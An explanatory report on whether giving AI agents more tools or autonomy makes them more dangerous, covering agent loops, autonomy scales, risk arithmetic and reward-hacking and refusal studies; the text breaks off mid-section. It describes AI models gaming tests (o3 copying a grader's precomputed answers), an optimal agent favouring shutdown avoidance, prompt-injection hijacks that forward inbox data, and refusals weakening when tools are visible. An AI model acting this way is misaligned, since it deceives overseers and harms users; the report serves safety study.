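# Limiting an AI System's Capabilities or Its Autonomy: Does Giving It More Tools Make It More Dangerous?

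## Capability, tools, permissions and autonomy

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call to do something, such as search the web, delete a file or make a payment. A model that can only draft replies to customers could also send them if it had an email tool and software to carry out its calls. Companies now sell agents that write code, answer customers and manage inboxes. These agents can directly do damage that a chatbot could do only if a person acted on its words.

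To make an AI system safer, engineers can weaken the model so that it fails at dangerous tasks, take away some of its tools and data, or make it stop more often and wait for a person. In everyday speech, people call all three "limiting the AI", and when they argue about whether tools make AI dangerous, they tend to switch from one kind of limit to another without noticing.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no accepted definition of "agent". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Both companies still build agents in much the same way, and the mechanism is easier to define than the term.

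### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the details of that product left out, it runs like this:

1. The software around the model assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the user's request, some standing instructions, and a list of the available tools with the inputs each one takes.
2. The software sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a message for the user or a request to call a tool.
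3. If the model has requested a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt back to the model, which can now take the result into account.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call.

A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls before step 5. Engineers call the surrounding software the harness.

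Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, and other code performs the operation. Every action therefore passes through ordinary software, which can block the request, alter it or hold it until a person has reviewed it, if its developers built it to do so. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox (a walled-off environment that restricts files and network access) covers only the product's own tool for running commands. Tools that the user connects from outside have to enforce their own limits. The prompt also describes the sandbox and tells the model when to ask the user before running a command. Such text may well influence the model, but it can't block a tool call as a sandbox can.

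### An office assistant

Suppose a small firm sets up an agent as an office assistant and connects it to the office manager's email, calendar, files and payment account. The manager asks it to handle the month's supplier invoices. The assistant searches the inbox, opens the attachments, compares them with the purchase orders on file and pays what is due. At least four separate facts about this arrangement affect how much could go wrong.

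*Capability* is what the system can succeed at if it tries, given its model and its tools. It includes whether the assistant can read a badly scanned invoice and whether it would notice that a supplier's bank details have changed since last month. A weak model may send the right sum to the wrong account even when it has a payment tool. Without that tool, even a strong model that can explain exactly how invoice fraud works can't make a payment.

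*Permission* is what the surrounding software technically lets the agent do. The payment tool might accept any payee and any amount, or only known suppliers and sums under €500. Tools and permissions together determine the agent's *action space*, the set of actions open to it at a given moment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term in nearly the same way, to mean everything the agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

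*Authorization* is what the user or operator has agreed the agent may do, and it can be much narrower than what the software allows. The manager has agreed that the agent may pay invoices that match a purchase order, but the software may also let it pay invoices that don't. An action that the software allows but nobody has authorized is *overreach*, whether or not it causes damage. If the assistant deletes three years of old email to tidy the inbox, it has overreached even if nobody misses the messages.

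*Autonomy* is how far the agent acts without a person deciding, approving or watching. The manager might confirm every payment, confirm only the large ones, or just read a summary on Friday.

A system's capability, tools, permissions and autonomy vary separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points to systems with broad permissions that perform poorly on long tasks, and to highly capable systems that work under close supervision. None of the four shows how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action that is open to it. This likelihood, called its *propensity*, has to be measured separately.

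### Autonomy as a setting

Scales of autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels for automated driving. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels, each defined by the role the user plays. For the invoices, they would look roughly like this:

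| Level | User's role | The office assistant at work |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The manager works through the invoices and calls on the assistant for single steps, such as extracting a total. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The two draw up a plan and divide the work. The manager can take over the assistant's share at any time. |
| L3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and does the work, and asks for the manager's preferences along the way. The manager can send comments but may have no means of taking over. |
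| L4 | Approver | The assistant works alone and contacts the manager only at a blocker, such as a missing password or a payment that needs sign-off. |
| L5 | Observer | The assistant does everything. The manager can read the log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision that can be separated from its capabilities. To support this, they fix a model, a set of tools, a computer environment and one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), then sketch how the same agent would handle the request at each of the five levels. The model does not have to change between L1 and L5. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the tools available. For example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day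 has low agency and high autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

Products on the market support the idea that autonomy is adjustable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 deployed agents and found that many span several levels. Within one chat product, ordinary conversation is at L1 and a "deep research" mode is at L3 to L5. HubSpot's Breeze, a business platform, operates at L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and at L5 once that agent responds to events by itself.

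Users also change how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for approval of each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent work, so the auto-approval rate alone overstates how much supervision they gave up.

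An agent's autonomy level is also only a limited guide to how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that needs one click of approval to do the same. If the user simply clicks, the two agents carry similar risks.

### Adding a second axis

A scale of autonomy leaves out what the system can perceive and affect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five levels of autonomy and adds five levels for this, which it calls agency. At the first level, the model works only on text that someone supplies. The second adds safe local tools, such as a checker that flags missing fields in a form, and the third adds read-only access to outside sources. The fourth allows changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts, and the fifth allows changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The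 office assistant moves from the third level to the fifth, with no change to the model, as the manager lets it read invoices, then prepare payments, then send them.

In this scheme, whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it, so a bank transfer is no easier to recall if a manager signed off on it. Agency is relative to the task, and a tool increases it only by widening the range of outcomes the agent can reach. A second calendar viewer doesn't increase the agency of an assistant that already has one.

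Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether the two axes are independent. Any combination is possible in principle, but they argue that in practice higher autonomy leaves people fewer chances to correct errors, so an agent can work reliably unsupervised only if its reach is small enough for the model to handle alone. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can run by itself because it only reads its outside sources. One that writes to official records works better with a human triggering each step. This is plausible, but the curves Safin and Balta draw to show the trade-off are sketches, and they say that turning them into measurements needs further empirical work.

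*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from ExxonMobil that grades each system from C1 to C5 for what it can technically do and from A1 to A5 for the autonomy the company allows it. "Permission" in the title means the organization's consent, which is closer to authorization as defined above. The capability grade sets the upper limit on autonomy, and a review of risk, reversibility and accountability then determines how far below that limit the system should run.

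Zheng and colleagues describe two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could manage whole workflows unsupervised (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but the company only lets it advise (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. The two cases are good evidence that a firm can deliberately give a system less autonomy than it is capable of handling, but they don't show that doing so prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave an evaluation of the framework to future work.

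### Where the separation blurs

Capability and tools are hard to keep apart because a tool usually adds some capability and some reach into the outside world. A sandboxed tool for running code lets the office assistant reconcile thousands of transactions that the model alone would probably get wrong, but gives it no new outside access. A payment tool mostly adds reach. Web search adds both, since the assistant becomes better informed and also starts to read pages that strangers wrote.

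The published frameworks all have this problem. Zheng and colleagues count the ability to call tools as one of the things that qualify a system for C3. Feng and colleagues treat tools as a matter of agency when they define their terms, but list them among the specifications that define an agent's capabilities when they propose certificates of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, combine the two in a measure they call efficacy, and note that the same model can have hugely different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. An experiment that compares a model with and without tools therefore changes two things at once. If harm increases, the system may have become better at the task or gained access to more of the world, and these causes call for different remedies.

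Autonomy can also refer to an agent's ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines it as the most complex class of tasks an agent completes reliably without help. On Mirsky's scale, an agent reaches the third level only if it recognizes when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files, placed its agents one level below that. An agent can score low on Mirsky's scale and high on Feng's, because an owner can leave an unreliable agent unsupervised.

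The term "capability" is even more ambiguous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "capability control" for a family of methods that includes both confining a system and weakening it. By his definition, taking away the assistant's payment tool and giving it a less intelligent model both count. In computer security, a capability is a token that identifies a resource and gives whoever holds it the right to use it. Revoking a capability in this sense changes a permission without changing the model's abilities.

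### Four routes to harm

The payment tool can cause losses for the firm or its customers in different ways. The simplest is misuse, where the user intends the harm. For example, a dishonest manager could have the assistant bill customers for work the firm never did.

A stranger can also take control of an agent through *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in content the agent will read. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the software security organization OWASP, describes an assistant that only needs to summarize incoming mail but whose email tool can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. The guide traces this to too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, and offers a fix for each. The developer can, respectively, install a tool that only reads mail, connect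 to the mail account with read-only access, or require the user to press "send". The first two fixes apply *least privilege*, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. OWASP ranked excessive agency sixth on its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications and now ranks it third (OWASP, 2026).

The assistant can make mistakes or overreach without anyone intending harm. It might misread a decimal point and pay ten times the bill, or take "deal with the invoices" as permission to cancel a supplier's contract.

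The last route is a model that pursues aims that conflict with its user's. Feng and colleagues suggest that such an agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions routinely. They pose this as an open question for designers and don't report having observed it.

The same limit can work well against one route to harm and do nothing against another. Requiring a manager to confirm each payment may stop a hijacked transfer, if the manager reads what is on the screen, but it won't stop fraud by the manager.

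Taken strictly, the claim that giving an AI system more tools necessarily makes it more dangerous covers every tool and every system, so one tool that lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged is enough to refute it. The redundant calendar viewer is one candidate. A more interesting one is an *escalation channel*, a tool with which the assistant can report a suspicious invoice to someone instead of continuing. But most tools could still raise the risk most of the time, and a firm about to connect its payment account needs to know how often that happens, by how much, and in what way.

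## Why more available actions can raise risk, and when they do not

An agent given a goal but no instructions has to work out how to reach it, and having more available actions gives it more ways to do so. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the argument that this leads to harm. They call a system more agentic the more it can reach a goal without being told how, affect the world without a person in between, act as if it pursues a measurable objective, and plan over long periods. Such a system searches a larger space of solutions, which may include better ones than a person would find, and this is a large part of its commercial appeal. The space may also include solutions that nobody wants. A program trained to maximize its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and kept driving in circles,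 collecting points without finishing the race. It exploited a flaw in the measure of success, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 public tools that developers had built for agents. He argues that the model determines how strongly an agent tends to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful actions. In his view, risk grows as tools move from reading to acting, from narrow to general purposes, from low to high stakes, from small-scale to widespread use, and from human to AI authorship. He estimates from downloads that the share of use going to tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar argument and advises policymakers to restrict what it calls affordances, the resources and opportunities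 through which a system can affect the world.

Even at its strongest, the argument that more tools mean more harm has a weak step, from a harmful action being available to an agent taking it. The argument is that every new tool adds actions, some of those actions can do harm alone or in combination, and a system that searches widely for ways to meet an imperfect goal will eventually take one of them. Stein himself stops short of that last step and writes that a large action space "does not itself constitute harm".

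### The worst action and the chosen action

Let A be an agent's action space, U(a) the score that action a gets on the agent's goal, and H(a) the harm that action causes. The agent picks the action in A with the highest U.

Adding actions to A gives a larger set B. B still contains every action in A, so the largest H in B is at least as large as the largest H in A. The worst available harm can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall.

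However, the harm of the action the agent actually picks can rise, fall or stay the same. If no new action scores higher than its previous choice, the agent keeps that choice and does the same harm. If a new action does score higher, the agent switches to it. That action may be more or less harmful than the old one, because the agent ranks actions by U and the setup assumes no relationship between U and H.

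Suppose the office assistant receives an invoice that lists a different bank account from last month's. It can pay the new account (U = 6, H = 5) or leave the invoice unpaid (U = 2, H = 1), so it pays. The table shows what happens when it gains a third action. All the scores are invented.

| Third action | U | H | What the assistant does | Harm done | Worst harm available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
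| None | – | – | Pays the new account | 5 | 5 |
| Pay the new account and settle next quarter in advance | 8 | 9 | Pays in advance | 9 | 9 |
| Look up the supplier's verified account and pay that | 9 | 0 | Pays the verified account | 0 | 5 |
| Delete the invoice | 1 | 7 | Pays the new account | 5 | 7 |

The lookup shows that more tools do not *necessarily* mean more harm. Someone who assessed the assistant by its most dangerous ability would object to adding the deletion, but adding it changes nothing as long as the assistant does the choosing and scores its options this way.

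*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents act when they recognize a risk, offers a test for when an extra action can help, which is whether any available action would both fulfill the user's request and avoid the risk. In the invoice example, no action does both at first. Paying fulfills the request and leaving the invoice unpaid avoids the risk, so a careful assistant would have to refuse, warn the manager or ask. With the lookup, the assistant can fulfill the request while avoiding the risk.

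Real tools usually add several actions at once. A connection to the supplier register might let the assistant read the verified account and also overwrite it. The harm from everyday work could then fall while the worst harm the assistant could do rises, and the firm would have to decide which matters more to it, unless it made the connection read-only.

The proof assumes that a new tool does not change the scores of existing actions. A backup tool breaks this assumption by making deletions less harmful, so even the worst case can improve. A new tool can also make the scores worse. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe after the agent received a harmless, useful skill.

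### When an attacker chooses

The worst case matters most when someone is looking for it. An attacker who hijacks the assistant through prompt injection effectively replaces its goal with their own. They may want money more than damage, so they won't always choose the most harmful action. But they can choose any action the software allows, and an extra one never puts them at a disadvantage. For example, they could use the delete action, which the assistant would have ignored, to hide a fraudulent invoice.

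Tools also affect whether the attack happens. Stein points out that an agent is more likely to encounter planted instructions if it browses the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has the tools to do so. A web browser therefore increases exposure even when it can't do much damage itself.

Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, calculated how fast the worst case can worsen as tools are added. He studied security software that relies on a manifest for each tool, which states what the tool may read and where its output may go. One wrong manifest for a confidential source can leave a path open for data to leak. If each of M such manifests is independently wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one open path is 1 − (1 − p)^M.

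Karunanithi set p at 8% and designated 30% of the tools as confidential sources. The share of simulated catalogs with an open path rose from 22% with 10 tools to 99% with 200. The manifests blocked about 92% of individual attacks at every catalog size, so a company that tracked only that number would see no deterioration.

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, though. When Karunanithi had fifteen language models write manifests, the mistakes clustered, because a model that made mistakes about one source tended to make them about others. With that much clustering, 35% to 51% of the 200-tool catalogs would have an open path. In his test of 114 real tools, the models' manifests blocked 89% of attacks, but 9 of the 15 catalogs had at least one open path. These figures cover only whether an open path exists, not the chance that an attacker finds it or that some other control stops the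 transfer.

When nobody is attacking, the worst available action matters only in proportion to how likely the agent is to take it. A firm then needs to estimate the expected harm, averaged over what the agent does in practice. A model with aims of its own is an intermediate case. It searches deliberately, as an attacker does, but for actions that serve its aims, and these may or may not be the most harmful ones available.

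### How combinations grow

Agents usually combine tools, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. Five tools form 10 pairs. If an agent makes four calls in a row and can repeat a tool, there are 5⁴ = 625 sequences. With 20 tools, there are 190 pairs and 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences. Quadrupling the number of tools therefore multiplies the number of four-call sequences by 256, before counting the different inputs each call could take.

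Most of these sequences are harmless because harm usually requires particular actions in a particular order. To leak data, for example, an agent has to read a confidential file and later send its contents somewhere. Opening the calendar four times and sending an email before reading the file are both valid sequences, but neither leaks the file.

Suppose that exactly one tool reads confidential files and exactly one sends email, so that leaking a file by email requires a read followed at some point by a send. With five tools, 113 of the 625 possible sequences contain that pattern, or 18%. With 20 tools, the number rises to 2,243 but the share drops to 1.4%. Most of these sequences would be innocent, such as reading a contract and then emailing a colleague about lunch. The larger number helps an attacker, who needs only one sequence that works. Neither percentage is the probability that an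 agent doing ordinary work will follow such a sequence, because agents don't choose their calls at random.

The more serious problem is that two harmless tools can be harmful together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that the union of two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe, using a formal model in which every set is either safe or unsafe. In this model, adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe, which is the worst-case rule applied to combinations. Every unsafe set contains at least one set from a finite list of minimal unsafe sets, each of which becomes safe if it loses any one member. An engineer who had this list could check a new tool against it without examining 160,000 sequences, and some practical rules do forbid particular combinations. Compiling the list is harder, because deciding whether a given set belongs on it is coNP-complete, which means that no known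 method is fast on all large cases.

### Whether an agent would seek more options

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect that an ideal agent would not ignore the extra options it receives. The growth in combinations may therefore matter even when no attacker is involved.

An agent reaches a junction where going left leads to one final state and going right leads to a choice between two. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and four of them put the reward of 3 on the right. An agent that always heads for the best reward will therefore go right under most assignments, because more of the final states are there.

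Turner and colleagues generalize this to Markov decision processes, which are models of an environment as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. E is an average over many possible reward functions. So a state has high power if the agent can do well from there whatever its goal. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3.

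Their theorems show that when the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions, under some further conditions. As a result, if shutdown is a single dead end and the agent could otherwise reach several lasting outcomes, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

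The assumptions are restrictive. The agent must act optimally in a finite environment that it observes completely, and the environment must have certain symmetries. "Most" means most ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states, with every shuffle counted equally. Developers don't choose goals this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal. They also construct an environment in which seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions.

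The theorems are also limited in what they show about tools, because they compare actions within a fixed environment and contain no term for harm. An assistant that keeps a payment login because it might be useful later is consistent with the theorems even if it harms no one. The theorems do support the idea that a sufficiently good optimizer would tend to accept extra access if offered it. Whether today's language models resemble such an optimizer is an empirical question.

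### Imperfect goals and a larger search

The CoastRunners program did minor harm because its score was a poor stand-in, or *proxy*, for winning the race. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens to proxies as an agent gains optimization power. They defined this as the effective search space of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. They trained small agents on proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then graded them on the true rewards.

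In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to shorten commutes and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway without slowing the others much. Larger ones learned to keep the car stopped on the ramp, which let the many cars already on the highway move faster but meant that the passengers in the stopped car never finished their commute. Out of nine proxies, five led to lower true reward as the networks grew, and in four of those five the behavior changed suddenly at some size.

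Pan and colleagues also varied the action space by itself, rounding the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps while keeping the network the same size. Finer control left the proxy reward roughly level and lowered the true reward. More available actions did produce a worse result here, but the evidence comes from a single simulation, and a finer accelerator is quite unlike a new tool. The Atari game was a counterexample, since larger networks flew better and did well on both the proxy and the true score.

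These agents were tiny by current standards and were not language models, so the measurements are mainly of historical interest. Later tests on coding agents gave mixed results. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 programming projects with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that used the features together. They measured reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Stronger models had smaller gaps, the reverse of the trend in the traffic simulation. However, the worst gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size, and letting agents search longer didn't reliably close them. The measure is imperfect because a weak model that honestly fails to make its features work together also produces a gap, which may explain part of the stronger models' advantage. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic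 Exploitation* (2026) found a pattern closer to the older result, with hacking in its coding environment appearing only above a certain model scale.

None of this isolates the effect of access, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) comes closer. Thaman gave 13 models released by the end of 2025 a command line, a Python interpreter and file access, then measured how often they took illegitimate shortcuts. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract matching records from a large log. It listed the directory, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them. When Thaman removed that folder from the agent's reach, o3 did the task without taking a shortcut.

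Across the benchmark, reducing file access cut the exploit rate by 36.9%. Combining it with stricter checks and protected grading files cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. On this benchmark, then, the models could complete their tasks without most of the access they were abusing.

Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the available shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including two that had never cheated on the standard tasks. So how likely a model is to take a harmful action depends partly on how hard the legitimate alternative is. A tool that makes honest work easier could therefore reduce cheating, although Thaman didn't test this.

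Restricting actions can also help during training. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a model trained to navigate screens with one action for clicking and another for declaring the task complete. The model exploited a loophole in the reward instead of learning to click its way to the target. Making the set of actions less diverse reduced the problem.

Some theory supports these results. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. It proves that when an agent can vary its policy continuously, the only unhackable proxies are trivial or equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a companion theorem, which says that if the set of policies is finite, then under a mild condition a useful unhackable proxy always exists. In principle,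 a designer can therefore make an imperfect goal safer by restricting what the agent can do, but the theorem doesn't help the designer find the right proxy.

Similarly, in the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer has specified the proxy in astronomical detail. If its capability is suitably constrained, some proxy does better than the status quo. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give the exact conditions under which endlessly optimizing an incomplete proxy drives the user's utility arbitrarily low. They also show that letting the user update the proxy during optimization can lead to better outcomes, which supports limiting autonomy instead of actions.

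How badly a proxy for a goal fails depends on how its errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if the gap between proxy and goal follows a normal distribution, the proxy becomes uninformative only slowly as an agent pushes it higher. If very large gaps are more common than that, pushing the proxy higher can eventually work against the goal.

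### Estimating the risk

To compare different kinds of limits, it helps to break the expected harm into parts:

Expected harm = Σ over harmful actions of P(attempt) × P(not stopped) × P(success) × severity

P(not stopped) is the chance that nothing blocks the action once the agent attempts it, and P(success) is the chance that an unblocked attempt works. A harmful sequence of calls counts as one action. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly separates the risk of an attempt from the risk of an effect.

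For the office assistant, consider three harmful actions over one month. The figures are illustrative and do not come from any measurement.

| Harmful action | Attempt | Not stopped | Success | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a fraudster's account | 5% | 80% | 90% | €20,000 | €720 |
| Sends confidential files to an outsider | 2% | 100% | 50% | €50,000 | €500 |
| Deletes files the firm needs | 4% | 100% | 100% | €5,000 | €200 |

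The total is €1,420 a month. Now change one thing at a time:

| Change | Payment | Leak | Deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €720 | €500 | €200 | €1,420 |
| Weaker model | €1,440 | €200 | €400 | €2,040 |
| Narrower permissions | €90 | €50 | €200 | €340 |
| Manager approves payments and reads them | €216 | €500 | €200 | €916 |
| Manager approves payments and mostly clicks | €648 | €500 | €200 | €1,348 |
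| Extra tool: look up verified accounts | €144 | €500 | €200 | €844 |

The weaker model makes twice as many bad payments and mistaken deletions, but succeeds in only 20% of leak attempts instead of 50%. It is the worst choice in this example because most of the expected loss comes from mistakes. If the main danger were something difficult to carry out, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, weakening the model could easily be the better choice.

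The narrower permissions restrict payments to registered accounts and stop most attachments from leaving the firm. They reduce P(not stopped) to 10% for payments and leaks but don't affect deletions. Removing the payment tool would reduce the payment loss to zero, but someone at the firm would then have to pay the invoices, and the formula leaves out any mistakes that person makes.

The attentive manager catches 70% of the bad payments that would otherwise go through, and the inattentive one catches 10%. Neither sees the leaks or deletions, because the assistant asks only about payments. The lookup tool cuts the chance of attempting a bad payment from 5% to 1%, so adding a tool lowers the total by about 40%. An escalation channel could work similarly.

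The ranking changes if a hijacker controls the assistant, which makes the chance of an attempt 100%. The expected loss from a fraudulent payment is then €14,400 with or without the lookup tool, because the hijacker has no interest in the verified account. Narrower permissions reduce that loss to €1,800. They also reduce the expected loss from a leak, from €25,000 to €2,500, while approval of payments makes no difference to it. A firm that worries mainly about honest mistakes might reasonably start with the lookup tool, and one that lets its assistant read mail from strangers should probably start with permissions.

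The calculation also treats the four factors as independent, which they may not be. A blocked agent may try another route. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* warns that external guardrails can suppress visible harm while the agent keeps attempting violations, so a firm that counts only its losses could conclude that an assistant is well behaved when the guardrails are merely blocking it. If the firm then loosened the permissions, the losses would return. The same study found that some models that complied fully with the rules in text-only settings shifted to high-risk behavior once they had tools that could execute actions, so the chance of an attempt can depend on the tools.

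## Whether tool access makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests

A model may refuse a harmful request in conversation and still carry it out when it has tools. To measure the tools' effect, an experiment has to keep the request fixed and change only its context. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) did this in September with eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect internally.

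They took their requests from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 110 openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport or stalking someone online. Each task requires two to eight tools. The tools are simulated and return prepared results, so a model that complies harms nobody.

AgentHarm had already found some evidence that models refuse less often when a task needs tools. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared its tasks with a second set of similar requests that a model could answer in text alone. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the text-only requests but only 50.0% of the tasks that needed tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, respectively. But the two sets differed in wording and in what they asked for, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

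### Separating the tools from the instructions

Rodríguez and colleagues kept the text of each AgentHarm request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it, which gave five conditions. They tried three wordings of the instructions in each condition so that the results wouldn't depend on a single phrase. The table shows how often the models refused. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate changed the most and Gemma-4-12B's the least.

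| Condition | Average of eight models | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation without tools | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Agent-style instructions, still no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools visible, model told to answer in prose | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| The same, plus agent-style instructions to call tools | 69% | 40% | 85% |
| Tools visible, model told to act | 53% | 10% | 78% |

The agent-style instructions alone made little difference. All eight models refused less often once they could see the tools, even though they were told to answer in prose. Making the tools visible accounted for 23% to 88% of the total drop in refusals, depending on the model and on whether the agent-style instructions told it to call tools. When the models were told to act, their refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower than in conversation.

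A model's refusal rate in conversation was also a poor predictor of its refusal rate with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often without tools, but their refusal rates were 68 points apart with them. Larger models didn't reliably do better either. The refusal rate fell much less for the 70-billion-parameter Llama than for the 8-billion-parameter one, but it fell more for the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models than for their smaller versions.

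However, the scoring method also differed between conditions. In the conditions with tools, Rodríguez and colleagues checked whether the model called the functions that the task required. In the other two, a judge model graded its text. This difference may explain some of the drop. It could also have made the drop look smaller than it was, since a model that helped in prose but ignored the visible tools might be counted as refusing.

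### A higher threshold for refusing

One possible explanation is that a model with tools no longer recognizes a request as harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. They subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. The difference defines a direction, and how far a new prompt's activations lie along it indicates how strongly the model represents the request as harmful.

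A direction learned only from conversations still helped separate harmful requests from harmless ones when the model had tools. A harmful tool request scored higher along it than a harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The information needed to identify the request as harmful was still present in the model, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

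With tools, the reading tracked harm as well as before, but it had to be higher for the models to refuse. The refusal threshold is the reading at which a model refuses half the time. In conversation, five of the eight models had thresholds below the reading of every harmful request in the test, so they refused nearly all of them. With tools, the threshold was higher and fell within the range of the harmful requests in all eight models. They refused most requests above it and complied with most below it.

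The gap in refusal rates between the two settings was largest, at 43 to 98 percentage points, for the third of requests with the lowest harm readings. It was smaller for the third with the highest readings, though it narrowed less in Llama-3.1-8B. Tools therefore seem to affect refusals more when a harmful request has a lower harm reading.

Rodríguez and colleagues also found signs that models process harm differently in the two settings. They identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting and switched them off. In all seven models with a conventional design, the harm signal in each setting weakened more when they switched off that setting's neurons than when they switched off the other setting's. The same test on attention heads, another component of the network, gave no consistent result.

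Refusals were also easier to break when the models had tools. The same automated attack, with the same budget, broke 92% of Qwen3-32B's refusals in the tool setting and 8% in conversation. For Gemma-4-12B, the figures were 20% and 0%.

These results don't show where the higher threshold comes from. It could come from the original training, from safety training that consisted mostly of conversations, or from later training on tool use. The experiments were also run with the models' extended reasoning switched off where possible, and a model that reasons before it acts might behave differently.

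### Image tools and context dilution

A tool that can send email or move money gives a model a new way to do harm, and having the tool may also change how the model behaves. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) removed the first effect by using tools that only help a model examine a picture.

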